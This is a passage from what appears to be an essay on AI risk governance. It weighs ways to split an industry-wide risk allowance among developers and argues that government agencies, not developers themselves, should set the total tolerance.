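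Dividing an industry total is harder. Equal shares would be simple, but each new developer would reduce everyone else's allowance. With a total of 0.002, a 21st developer would cut each share from 0.0001 to about 0.000095. Shares based on use would treat customers of large and small companies alike, but would let the largest companies cause the most harm. Developers could also trade allowances, so that those with cheap safety measures would reduce risk more, but nobody can currently check the estimates they would be trading.

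The limit on the escalation share doesn't have to be divided this way. If no developer's share is above 0.25, the industry's share can't be above 0.25 either, no matter how many developers there are. A fixed standard can also apply to everyone without adjustment. Only the limits on incidents and catastrophes per year have to shrink as the industry grows.

Somebody has to choose the total. A developer can choose a tolerance for its own models, but it has no authority to decide how much risk all its competitors may add. In *Establishing AI Risk Thresholds*, Behrens and Özcan compared AI with nuclear power, aviation, food and medicines. In those four industries, government agencies commonly define the acceptable level of risk and companies must show that they meet it, while AI has relied mainly on developers governing themselves.
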